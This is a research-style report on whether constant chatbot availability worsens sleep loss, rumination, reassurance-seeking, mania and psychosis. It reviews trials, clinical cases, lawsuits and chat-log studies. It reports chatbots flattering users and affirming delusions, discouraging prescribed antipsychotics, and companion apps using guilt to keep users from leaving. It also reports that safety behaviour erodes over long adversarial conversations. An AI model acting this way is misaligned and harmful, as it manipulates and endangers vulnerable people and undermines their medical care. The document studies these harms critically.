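If worry helps maintain delusions, reducing worry should weaken them. Freeman, Dunn and colleagues tested this in *Effects of cognitive behaviour therapy for worry on persecutory delusions in patients* (2015) with 150 people whose delusions had lasted at least three months. They randomly assigned 73 to standard care plus six sessions of therapy for worry, and 77 to standard care alone. The therapists taught patients to confine worry to a set period of about 20 minutes a day and to plan activities for the times when they usually worried most. The therapists did not dispute the delusions.

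Over 24 weeks the therapy reduced worry (*d* = 0.47) and delusions (*d* = 0.49). The average delusion score fell from 18.7 to 13.6 with the therapy, and from 18.0 to 16.4 without it. In a mediation analysis, the reduction in worry accounted for 66% of the effect on delusions.

Random assignment makes the trial good evidence that the therapy weakened delusions. The evidence that it did so by reducing worry is weaker, as with sleep in the OASIS trial, because patients were not randomly assigned to worry less. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that delusions could have eased first, leaving patients with less to worry about. The comparison group had no extra time with a therapist, so the therapist's attention may have helped. The trial comes closer than most research to testing a time limit on dwelling on a problem, but it tested the whole therapy and cannot show what the 20-minute rule contributed.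 The patients also chose to follow that rule, with a therapist's help.

Experiments on rumination are fewer and less clear. *Experimental studies of paranoid thinking in clinical and nonclinical populations* (Ellett, Varese and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 studies with 3,898 participants. The experimental procedures increased paranoia by a medium amount on average (*g* = 0.51, on a scale similar to *d*). Only one study, Martinelli, Cavanagh and Dudley's *The impact of rumination on state paranoid ideation in a non-clinical sample* (2013), set out to induce rumination. The others used methods such as excluding people from a computer ball game, so the average is very weak evidence about rumination.

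McKie, Askew and Dudley (2017), in *An experimental investigation into the role of ruminative and mindful self-focus*, made 32 people without psychosis mildly paranoid, then had each do eight minutes of rumination and eight minutes of mindful attention to themselves. Paranoia fell after the mindful exercise but did not change after rumination, and the researchers concluded that rumination had kept it going. The study had no group that did neither exercise, so it is hard to know whether the paranoia would have faded on its own.

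Hartley, Bucci and Morrison (2017), in *Rumination and psychosis*, tested whether rumination leads people to hear voices and found no effect. They showed 102 university students and staff a film of an assault, then had them either ruminate about it or do something distracting. Those who had ruminated heard no more words in ambiguous sounds than those who had been distracted. The two groups differed only modestly in how much they dwelt on the film, so the experiment may have been a weak test. Hartley and colleagues suggest that rumination might worsen voices once they have begun, without causing them.

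### Mania and suicidal thinking

People in a manic episode often dwell on good feelings, which psychologists call positive rumination. The usual definition of rumination leaves this out. *Psychometric properties and utility of the Responses to Positive Affect questionnaire* distinguishes thinking about a good mood to intensify it from thinking about one's own good qualities and goals. A man who stays up telling a chatbot how brilliantly his mind is working is dwelling on his good mood, and if he goes on to describe the company he will found, he is dwelling on his goals.

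This could plausibly make mania worse, but the evidence is thin. *Rumination in bipolar disorder*, a 2012 review, found that people with bipolar disorder ruminate about positive things when hypomanic and possibly when manic, but it was unclear whether this worsens or prolongs the high mood. Such rumination could simply be how a high mood feels. Ordinary rumination may even have the opposite effect. In *The Dynamics of Mood and Coping in Bipolar Disorder*, ordinary rumination predicted a drop in positive mood among people with few manic symptoms, though not among those with many.

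A treatment that reduced positive rumination could show whether mania then eases, as the worry trial did for delusions. *The effect of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy on rumination* reports an attempt at this in about 30 patients with bipolar disorder, but the therapy changed neither their positive rumination nor their manic symptoms, so the question remained open. Interviews with patients for *Understanding, treating, and renaming grandiose delusions* led to the hypothesis that people may sustain a belief in their own special powers or importance by returning to it and elaborating on it, much as worry may sustain a fear of persecution.

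Far more studies connect rumination with suicidal thinking, but they are correlational. *The Relationship between Depressive Symptoms, Rumination, and Suicide Ideation* cites research that found suicidal thoughts are more common in people who ruminate, particularly those with symptoms of depression. Some people also ruminate about suicide itself. *Rumination as a Transdiagnostic Phenomenon in the 21st Century* describes these thoughts as so persistent that they interfere with whatever the person is doing. Researchers could hardly ask people in a suicidal crisis to ruminate, so laboratory experiments are unlikely to provide direct evidence of cause.

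The type of rumination may matter as well. Researchers distinguish brooding, a passive focus on one's symptoms and shortcomings, from reflection, deliberate thinking aimed at solving the problem. *Examining the role of brooding, distress, and negative urgency in dysregulated behaviors* cites studies in which brooding was a risk factor for suicidality and reflection may have protected against it. But *Global and reflective rumination are related to suicide attempts* found that reflection was also associated with suicide attempts in patients with major depression. Perhaps people in more danger try harder to understand their distress, or reflection turns into brooding when they find no solution. A thoughtful conversation in which a chatbot helps someone reflect on why they feel suicidal is therefore not necessarily safe.

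### How reassurance feeds itself

Reassurance relieves anxiety at first, which is why people can get stuck seeking it. When the chatbot tells the woman that her email was perfectly polite, her anxiety drops. Because asking removed something unpleasant, she becomes more likely to ask again, a process psychologists call negative reinforcement. Then she notices that she left out the word "thanks", the doubt returns, and she asks again.

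The relief also prevents her from learning that she didn't need it. In exposure and response prevention, the most extensively supported psychological treatment for OCD, patients face something they fear without performing the ritual that usually calms them. They learn when what happens differs from what they predicted. If the woman left her phone alone until morning, she might get a friendly reply and discover that she could tolerate not knowing. Reassurance at midnight ends the uncertainty before she can find this out.

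Other people usually slow this cycle because relatives get tired, friends object, and therapists set limits. Zaboski and colleagues cite evidence that when relatives keep answering, symptoms often worsen and treatment tends to work less well. But severe illness may also make patients press their relatives harder, so this link does not prove that the answers cause the harm. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* (Haciomeroglu, 2020) reports more guilt among people who sought reassurance more intensely, but the guilt could be either a cause or a result of asking.

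A chatbot could speed up the cycle in several ways. It answers in seconds, so the doubt has no time to fade by itself. It often sounds more certain than a husband who says the email was probably fine. The woman can also rephrase her question until the answer addresses her exact fear. Her husband might put up with three questions in an evening, but the chatbot will keep answering, so she could ask it forty, and each round of relief may strengthen the urge to ask again.

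Zaboski and colleagues stress that a person who answered instantly, confidently and without limit would cause the same problem. They acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from a chatbot interferes with this kind of learning, so their argument rests on the similarity between a chatbot and an obliging relative.

They also expect the purpose of chatbot use to predict harm better than the amount. A daily limit of an hour would not stop someone from asking forty one-minute questions for reassurance, while someone else might spend three hours translating documents without harm. Although OCD is not one of the crises this report covers, constant reassurance could contribute to one if it kept a vulnerable person awake and anxious. In the experiment by Reeve and colleagues, three nights of short sleep made people more anxious and more paranoid.

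### Can a chatbot break the cycle?

A chatbot may also interrupt rumination for a while just by changing the subject. In *Regulating Rumination by Anger*, researchers made people ruminate and then put them in an angry, joyful or neutral mood. Participants became less sad and tense, and the researchers thought this was mainly because the new task distracted them. The mindful exercise that McKie and colleagues tested is also simple enough for a chatbot to guide.

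Chatbots can follow a structured technique, too. *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025) describes a chatbot that helped people examine and reconsider negative thoughts. Mental health professionals judged that it kept to the method and held natural, in-depth conversations, but they criticised its use of praise and warmth and its poor understanding of context. Across 95 conversations, users sent an average of 7.6 messages per conversation and never more than 18. These conversations were much shorter than the woman's night of questions, but the study did not measure whether they reduced rumination.

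A chatbot's availability at night could be an advantage, because people have to resist the urge to ruminate or ask for reassurance when it arises. In the worry trial, therapists telephoned or texted patients between sessions to encourage them to try what they had learned. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that someone with OCD could similarly use a chatbot to rehearse a plan agreed with their therapist.

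A user can also instruct a chatbot in advance to refuse reassurance. Zaboski and colleagues warn that chatbots do not always follow such instructions and that a distressed person can open a new conversation without them. Some patients might begin checking repeatedly that the chatbot will refuse. When it does, they may turn to search engines, forums or relatives.

A chatbot could answer the woman's first question about the email properly. At her third question, it could tell her that it has nothing new to add, offer to draft a short message for the morning, and suggest that she put the phone down. Researchers could test this approach without closing the service at night. They could randomly assign users to this version or one that keeps answering, then measure how often they asked again, how long they slept, and how anxious they were the next day.

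## Clinical cases involving chatbots and lost sleep

Psychiatrists have begun to publish reports on patients who lost sleep, used a chatbot heavily and became manic or psychotic, sometimes all within a week. The order of events in each case can help show whether using the chatbot kept the patient awake or only filled hours when they were already awake.

### A week of little sleep in London

In the most detailed report, doctors at St George's Hospital in London treated a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the following week he became euphoric and restless, his thoughts raced, and he slept a total of about five hours in six nights.

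During that week he also had long, emotionally intense conversations with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to make sense of his drug experience. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. He gave Shah and Morrin a transcript that runs from after the drug use until he was in the emergency department. In it, ChatGPT told him that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment" and played down the possibility that he was manic. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited ChatGPT's advice when he refused to take it.

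Some of the chatbot's advice was sensible, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he reported insomnia, it replied that he was "just glowing from the inside out". Even good advice about sleep has limited value from a service that will answer the next message anyway, whereas a friend could have told him to go to bed and ended the conversation.

Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, which allows them to keep a patient in hospital for up to 28 days for assessment. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose beliefs weakened. But he was also taking olanzapine and a sleeping pill and seeing a psychologist, so it is unclear how much the chatbot ban contributed to his recovery. He later spent six weeks in a private unit, where he was hypomanic at first and refused olanzapine,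 but still recovered.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode and that any contribution from the chatbot is speculative. The drug use came first, and the insomnia, symptoms and long conversations followed within days, too close together to separate.

The patient thought the chatbot's availability mattered. Writing after he recovered, he described the conversation as "never-ending because the computer can always reply". He said he became attached to the chatbot and stopped listening to his family, friends and doctors. But he reported that a different language model, given the same prompt, suggested he talk to a doctor. If that model was just as available, the content of ChatGPT's replies may have done more harm than its constant availability.

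### Two hospital stays in San Francisco

In a case from San Francisco, the sleep loss clearly began before the chatbot use. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of mania or psychosis who was taking a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and an antidepressant. After what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o for everyday questions. She then began asking it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself.

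She spent another sleepless night trying to get the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother. It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full copy of his consciousness was impossible, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. She recovered on medication and went home after a week.

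Her job caused the first of her two sleepless periods, and she spent the second talking to the chatbot. Without the chatbot, she might have gone to bed, and sleeping that night might have prevented the episode. But she was grieving, taking a stimulant and perhaps already becoming manic, so she might equally have stayed awake searching through her brother's old posts. Pierre and colleagues thought she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep and increased activity.

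She relapsed three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She was having extensive conversations with ChatGPT again, though OpenAI had replaced the model with GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Her delusions about her brother returned after air travel left her short of sleep, and she needed another three days in hospital. Pierre and colleagues say the new delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, and they take this as support for the view that its role was coincidental.

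She relapsed even with the more resistant model, and both of her episodes followed sleep loss unrelated to a chatbot. This fits sleep loss as a trigger for psychosis in vulnerable people better than it fits flattery. But she had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant, and either change could have contributed.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) says the patient's symptoms emerged after about two sleepless nights of intensive interaction with AI. This makes the chatbot appear responsible for all of her lost sleep, but according to the original report, she had not yet used a chatbot on the first sleepless night.

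### Two cases in which heavy use may have come first

A case from New Hampshire comes closer to supporting the claim about availability. In *Machine Madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) describe a 41-year-old man who used AI in his freelance work. His father said he was sleeping very little because he was working longer and longer hours with it. The man came to believe that "unseen forces" were targeting him because of this work, and he called the police from a hotel. He declined psychiatric admission and left the emergency department the next day.

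Caldwell and Ho suggest a feedback loop in which he felt driven to work longer with AI, lost sleep and became more unwell. But he had previously become psychotic after using drugs, and he was again taking cannabis and testosterone. His urge to keep working could also have been an early symptom of the episode. His father's account indicates that the work with AI was cutting into his sleep, but not why he felt unable to stop.

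*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports the longest interval between the start of chatbot use and a crisis, in a 13-year-old girl in London. Her parents brought her to hospital after seven days of total insomnia, confusion and strange behaviour. She believed she had special powers and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot on her phone, going back three months. "I would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it," she said later, calling it a replacement friend.

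Her chatbot use therefore began well before the week without sleep. If she regularly gave up five hours of sleep at night, she lost more than the volunteers in Reeve and colleagues' study, and possibly for far longer. But the report does not include how often she stayed up, or whether these nights began at the start of the three months or near the end. She may also have been unable to sleep for other reasons.

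Her other risk factors included a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms, a family history of mood disorders, and recent stress from school and romantic rejection. Just before the crisis she probably had a virus and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her mania cleared over three weeks of treatment, but she became depressed about two months after the crisis, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. Given her family history, she might have developed it anyway, perhaps later or less severely.

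### Hours of use in lawsuits against OpenAI

Lawsuits and news reports give larger figures for chatbot use but much less medical information. An expert warned in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that press reports may omit important facts, such as a family history of schizophrenia. The expert also said that people in these reports often stay up all night and withdraw from others, which would be bad for anyone's mental health. Plaintiffs also have an interest in blaming the product, and their claims below are allegations.

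Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break the encryption protecting global payments. According to the business publication The Logic, his complaint describes more than 300 hours of conversation over 21 days in May 2025. That is an average of more than 14 hours a day, leaving less than ten for sleep, meals, work and his children. This does not prove that he slept too little, because he could have slept eight hours a night and done little else.

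In CP24's *Ontario man alleges ChatGPT caused delusions, sues parent company OpenAI* (2025), Brooks said that he had no history of mental illness and that the experience left him with extreme anxiety and paranoia that affected his sleep. In his account, disturbed sleep was a result of the crisis. He said he came out of his delusions after a rival company's chatbot told him that ChatGPT's claims were false. A different chatbot also gave a better answer in the St George's case.

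His earlier history also makes it harder to blame availability alone. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), his lawyers say he used ChatGPT for emails and work tasks for nearly two years before it suddenly changed. It was available at all hours during that time. If the lawyers are right, constant availability did not harm him until the chatbot began to behave differently. Availability may still have contributed afterwards, by letting him spend 14 hours a day on a conversation that a less available service would have cut short.

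Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity professional, alleges that ChatGPT led him to believe he had found a way to travel faster than light. Good Morning America reports that his lawsuit describes an average of 730 messages a day and inpatient treatment for mania and psychosis. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's summary, he spent 63 days in hospital between May and August 2025.

His lawyers point out that 730 messages a day is one every two minutes around the clock. But sending 730 messages at one a minute would take about 12 hours, so even this figure does not show how much he slept. Very heavy messaging could also be a symptom of mania, since people with mania often talk fast and find it hard to stop.

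Two other plaintiffs describe opposite orders of events. Canadian Lawyer's *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* reports that a man named Lines was already in a manic episode when he turned to ChatGPT, which allegedly encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. In Futurism's *Reality Break*, a man named Jacquez describes staying up all night to talk to what he believed was a conscious spiritual being. He became aggressive, threatened suicide and went back into hospital. His false belief gave him a reason to stay awake, and the chatbot was available all night. If his account is accurate, that availability probably caused him to lose sleep, although he had already begun to lose touch with reality.

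The table compares the order of events in six of these cases, counting the San Francisco woman's two episodes separately.

| Case | What came before the heavy chatbot use | When the sleep loss began |
|---|---|---|
| London man | Several recreational drugs | In the same week as the long conversations |
| San Francisco woman, first episode | Sleep loss at work, while taking a stimulant | Before she first used a chatbot |
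| San Francisco woman, relapse | An earlier psychotic episode | Around a period of air travel |
| New Hampshire man | An earlier psychosis linked to drugs | As he worked longer hours with AI |
| London girl | Anxiety and depressive symptoms | During the three months of chatbot use, or in the final week |
| Lines | A manic episode | Not reported |
| Jacquez | Belief that the chatbot was conscious | Once he was staying up to talk to it |

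Suicidal crises are largely missing from these accounts of lost sleep. The Logic reports that four of the seven lawsuits filed together with Brooks's concern people who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. But someone could have long conversations with ChatGPT for months without losing much sleep.

### Record reviews in Denmark and Tennessee

The Danish review used the records of a whole health service, so it didn't rely on the cases that attract reporters. It covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers searched more than ten million staff notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, according to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*. They found 181 relevant notes about 126 patients and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of those patients, or about one in 1,400 of everyone in the review.

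Delusions had worsened in 11 of the 38 patients. In six, the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about ways to harm themselves. Five had used it to count calories in ways that aggravated an eating disorder, and a few had worsening mania. In the notes, 32 patients also appeared to use chatbots constructively, to ask about their symptoms, seek informal talk therapy or find company. Another 20 used chatbots for practical tasks.

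Some of the 38 might have become worse even without a chatbot. The researchers stress that their review does not show a direct causal link, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

Neither Petrova nor Aarhus University reports figures on the patients' sleep. Abesadze and colleagues point out that the researchers did not systematically assess how much or how intensively patients used chatbots. A clinical note that a patient's mania had worsened with ChatGPT could refer to a few minutes of use in the afternoon or to hours of use overnight.

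The review at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee also reports no results on sleep or hours of use. Of its 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 60.7% were in a first episode, and the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64.3%. Another 28 of the 73 patients Bergson and colleagues identified had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had talked to a chatbot. People can evidently develop delusions about AI as earlier patients did about radio or television, so a delusion about ChatGPT is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

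Bergson and colleagues also found that most of the "AI psychosis" cases dated from after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, which they describe as a more sycophantic model. But about 56% of the period they searched came after the release, so more than half of the cases would be expected to fall after it even at a constant rate, and more people were using chatbots by then. A true rise after the release would suggest that the content of the replies mattered, because the release did not make ChatGPT any more available at night.

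### A possible path from late-night chats to mania

The hypothesis that chatbots can push vulnerable people towards mania involves several proposed mechanisms. Shah and Morrin cite Østergaard, who led the Danish review, as suggesting that a chatbot may worsen mania by reflecting a user's high mood back at them, a kind of emotional contagion. A chatbot can also keep up with racing thoughts that would exhaust a friend, help turn an impulsive idea into a plan, and keep the conversation going through the night, so that the user loses sleep.

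Availability matters most for that last route. Suppose a student who is vulnerable to bipolar disorder has an exciting idea at 11 p.m. A friend might not reply until morning, after the student has slept, but a chatbot replies at once. It suggests a company name, then drafts a budget and a letter to investors, and at 4 a.m. the student is still awake. By the third such night, the student may no longer feel tired. The cycle that Wehr and colleagues described, in which mania and lost sleep worsen each other, could then continue even if the chatbot became unavailable.

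Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, list "persistent accessibility" as a chatbot feature that may interact with a person's existing vulnerability to psychosis. They present this as a hypothesis to test and make no causal claim.

It is plausible that chatbot use leads to lost sleep and that lost sleep leads to mania. Earlier research supports the idea that losing whole nights of sleep can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, but the evidence that chatbots cause the lost sleep is much weaker. The London girl's case fits this explanation best, because her chatbot use began long before her week of insomnia. In the San Francisco case, the patient may have stayed up a second night using the chatbot after working through the first. In the St George's case, chatbot use could have prolonged sleeplessness that drugs had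 probably started.

Lost sleep cannot be the whole explanation, though. A Danish student in his twenties, with no history of mental illness and no drug use, had a severe manic episode during eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. The chatbot repeatedly confirmed his belief that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market. His family had noticed him sleeping less than usual on a trip at the start of those weeks, but his smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. His doctors believe that the chatbot helped to cause the episode. If they are right, it did so mostly without reducing his sleep, and cutting off access at midnight might not have prevented the episode.

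Chatbots can also make an illness worse by interfering with treatment. Abesadze and colleagues summarise the case of a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah. It supported his fear that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him not to take his medication. He improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him rebuild contact with other people. His illness began before the heavy use, but the chatbot could have prolonged it, again without necessarily affecting his sleep.

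### Why the cases do not establish a cause

The psychiatrist Karthik Sarma, one of Pierre's co-authors, told UCSF about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania rather than a cause, and heavy chatbot use could be a symptom too. Alternatively, Sarma says, a chatbot might bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or make an illness that was already coming arrive sooner or become more severe.

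Chance alone would produce many cases in which chatbot use and lost sleep come before mania. Suppose that 10,000 people in a country become manic next year, that half of them use chatbots regularly, and that three-quarters sleep badly just before the episode. Even if chatbots had no effect, about 3,750 people would have used a chatbot and slept badly before becoming manic, and psychiatrists could write a striking report on any of them.

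Reviews that combine such reports have the same problem. Abesadze and colleagues list sleep disturbance and prolonged use among the common contributing factors in what they call 35 reported instances, but many of the 35 are commentaries, literature reviews or studies of chatbots designed for therapy. Their table records sleep loss in only two reports of actual patients, the ones from San Francisco and New Hampshire. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that existing evidence can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that it does.

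Recovery after a patient stops using a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot contributed to the illness. Doctors usually restrict the chatbot in the same week that they start medication and restore sleep, as they did at St George's. The Danish student's symptoms eased in hospital even though he kept using ChatGPT and it kept confirming his delusions. He also never took the antipsychotic that his doctors prescribed when he left. Some episodes end whatever the patient does, so it is hard to attribute recovery to any one change.

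The cases still show that the path is possible, and they show what researchers should record. A useful case report would give the time of each message, the patient's sleep each night, any drugs or medicines, and the date relatives first noticed a change. Morrin and colleagues call for clinicians to collect suspected cases systematically, with patients' consent to link their transcripts to their health records. They want to replace anecdotes with "denominators and effect sizes", meaning how many people were exposed and how much their risk changed. These records would let researchers check whether late-night chatbot use comes before a person's first symptoms or only after.

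## How long and how late distressed people use chatbots

Case reports and lawsuits describe heavy chatbot users who ended up in hospital or in court. The argument's fourth premise concerns a much larger group: everyone at risk who might lose sleep or ruminate more because a chatbot is always available. Usage records from ordinary people test this premise better, although they show only when people were typing, not when they slept.

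### Late-night conversations and depression

In spring 2026, Sehgal and colleagues recruited 766 ChatGPT users in the United States, Britain and Canada who agreed to donate their whole chat history, a total of 187,093 conversations. The participants also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms. The 195 people who scored in that range had 14.2% of their conversations between 23:00 and 04:59, compared with 9.7% for the other 571.

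The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small for a typical person. The median participant in each group had roughly 100 conversations over about a year. At these rates, someone with moderate symptoms would have had 14 of them at night, and someone without such symptoms about ten. Four extra late conversations in a year would cause little loss of sleep. A few people could still be up with ChatGPT every night without the averages showing it.

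The figures also can't show that ChatGPT kept anybody awake. Depression often disturbs sleep, and a person who is already awake at two in the morning has more chances to start a conversation then. The PHQ-8 includes questions about trouble sleeping and tiredness, so poor sleepers are more likely to land in the higher-scoring group whatever they do at night. Sehgal and colleagues list insomnia, anxious rumination, loneliness, caring for someone, shift work and ordinary differences in routine as possible explanations, but they measured none of these. A late conversation might even have helped someone get back to sleep by settling a worry.

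In the last 14 days before the questionnaire, the two groups' night-time shares were 14.5% and 9.4%, almost the same as over the whole history. If people turned to ChatGPT at night mainly during a bout of low mood, the groups should have differed most in those last weeks. The similarity suggests a lasting difference between the groups, such as later bedtimes or long-standing symptoms, though the two-week figures are based on only about seven conversations per person.

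The night-time share also counts conversations, not minutes, so a two-minute question at 23:10 counts as much as a conversation that runs from 01:00 to 05:00. Most of the late conversations may not have been about distress, since mental health was the topic of only 5.7% of conversations in the higher-scoring group and 3.1% in the other. The higher-scoring group did return to the subject more persistently, with more months in which it made up over 5% of their conversations.

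### A trial with five minutes a day

A trial can separate some of these explanations by assigning people to different kinds of chatbot use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss anything they liked, a set personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for) or a set impersonal one.

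The randomised trial did not assign how long participants talked to the chatbot, so its results on time spent, which newspapers and campaigners would most like to use, are correlations.

| Comparison | What made people differ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive voice or text | Random assignment | 6.2 minutes a day with the voice, 4.4 with text |
| Either voice or text, at equal daily time | Random assignment, then adjustment for time | Less loneliness and emotional dependence with a voice |
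| Personal or open topics, at equal daily time | Random assignment, then adjustment for time | Slightly more loneliness but less dependence with personal topics |
| More or less daily time | The participants' own choices | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use with more time, and less contact with other people |

The first row is the clearest evidence that a chatbot's design affects how long people use it. But speaking takes longer than reading, so the extra minutes may not mean that people found the voice harder to leave. The next two rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare voice and text users who spent the same amount of time. The voice itself made people talk for longer, so the two groups reached that amount for different reasons, and comparing them can undo some of the benefit of random assignment.

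The result in the last row is the closest to the claim about availability, but it could reflect reverse causation. Fang and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. But a man whose partner moved out in the second week would have become lonelier and might have talked to ChatGPT more as a result, which would add to the link between longer use and loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Overall, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could account for both changes.

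These participants were very light users, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the trial required. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Effects that appear only after three hours of use, or only at four in the morning, would not show up. The four main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, so the results don't directly show effects on sleep either. To isolate the effect of time spent using a chatbot, researchers would have to assign that time at random.

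### Nineteen people in delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes far heavier use. The researchers collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, psychological harm from a chatbot. Many came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people with such experiences, and some had already appeared in the news. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusions. About half of the participants had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

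The logs contain 391,562 messages from users and chatbots, and two people's logs account for almost half of them. The heaviest user's log has 121,415 messages over 583 days, an average of 208 a day, about half of which the chatbot would have written. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067, and each of the 19 people had at least one conversation of 125 messages or more. Users can return to a conversation on another day, so even the longest may not have taken place in one sitting.

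Moore and colleagues used a language model to label each message with any of 28 codes that applied, such as a declaration of romantic interest or a claim by the chatbot to be conscious. They then compared how long conversations continued after messages with and without each code, adjusting for how far along the conversation already was. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a romantic message from the user or the chatbot as after messages without one. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or to have abilities it lacked, or told the user that their ideas were of historic or cosmic importance.

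These statements may keep people in the conversation. Someone who believes that a conscious being loves her has a reason to stay that someone drafting a letter lacks. But people who are already absorbed may also prompt the chatbot to make such statements. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. The logs are therefore consistent with influence in both directions. They are also consistent with growing mania or psychosis causing both the declarations and the long conversations.

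The labels are also imperfect. The language model and human readers agreed moderately well overall, but their agreement on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was barely better than chance (0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so that result is weak evidence. The 19 people are also a selected group, and the study had no comparison group. Other people may exchange as many messages without harm, but a study of people who came to harm would not include them.

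Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in the logs, though their definition includes merely summing up what the user had said. When sycophancy is that common, the amount of conversation is hard to separate from its content, so researchers cannot use these logs to test Nina Vasan's impression that time is the biggest factor.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

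Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. Many of these apps earn more money the more people use them, through advertising, subscriptions or purchases.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave a conversation with a chatbot. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell from the user. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in some of the longest conversations.

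The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with one of six emotional tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at something interesting that the user would miss. The 37% rate comes from short, casual chats with a simulated user, so it may not apply to someone in distress who has been chatting for three hours.

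In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these farewells increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times compared with ordinary replies. The effect is probably smaller than that sounds, because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. If someone would otherwise stay for five seconds, 14 times as long is 70 seconds. Some people stayed out of curiosity and others because they were annoyed and argued back, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, so a company that uses them may eventually lose customers.

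De Freitas and colleagues measured minutes, messages and words in staged chats, but not how a chatbot's appeal to keep talking affects someone's bedtime. A minute's delay matters little at noon, but at one in the morning the appeal could restart a conversation that a tired person had just managed to end. A lonely person might also find it harder to refuse than a paid participant did.

These apps are always available, and they also discourage users from leaving. A company could fix the second problem by letting users go when they say goodbye, without closing the app at night.

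### Drift as a rival explanation

Long conversations might also do harm because the chatbot gets worse as they go on. Researchers use the term "drift" for a gradual change in a chatbot's behaviour over a long conversation. If drift explains the harm, a person who talks for six hours is harmed by the replies in the last two hours, and would have been fine if those replies had been as sound as the first ones.

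OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. A probable reason is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier lapses, so one lapse makes the next more likely. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) found that the share of safe replies from three openly available models fell from at least 85% at the start to between 15% and 44% after about 50 exchanges with a simulated user who kept pressing for harmful advice.

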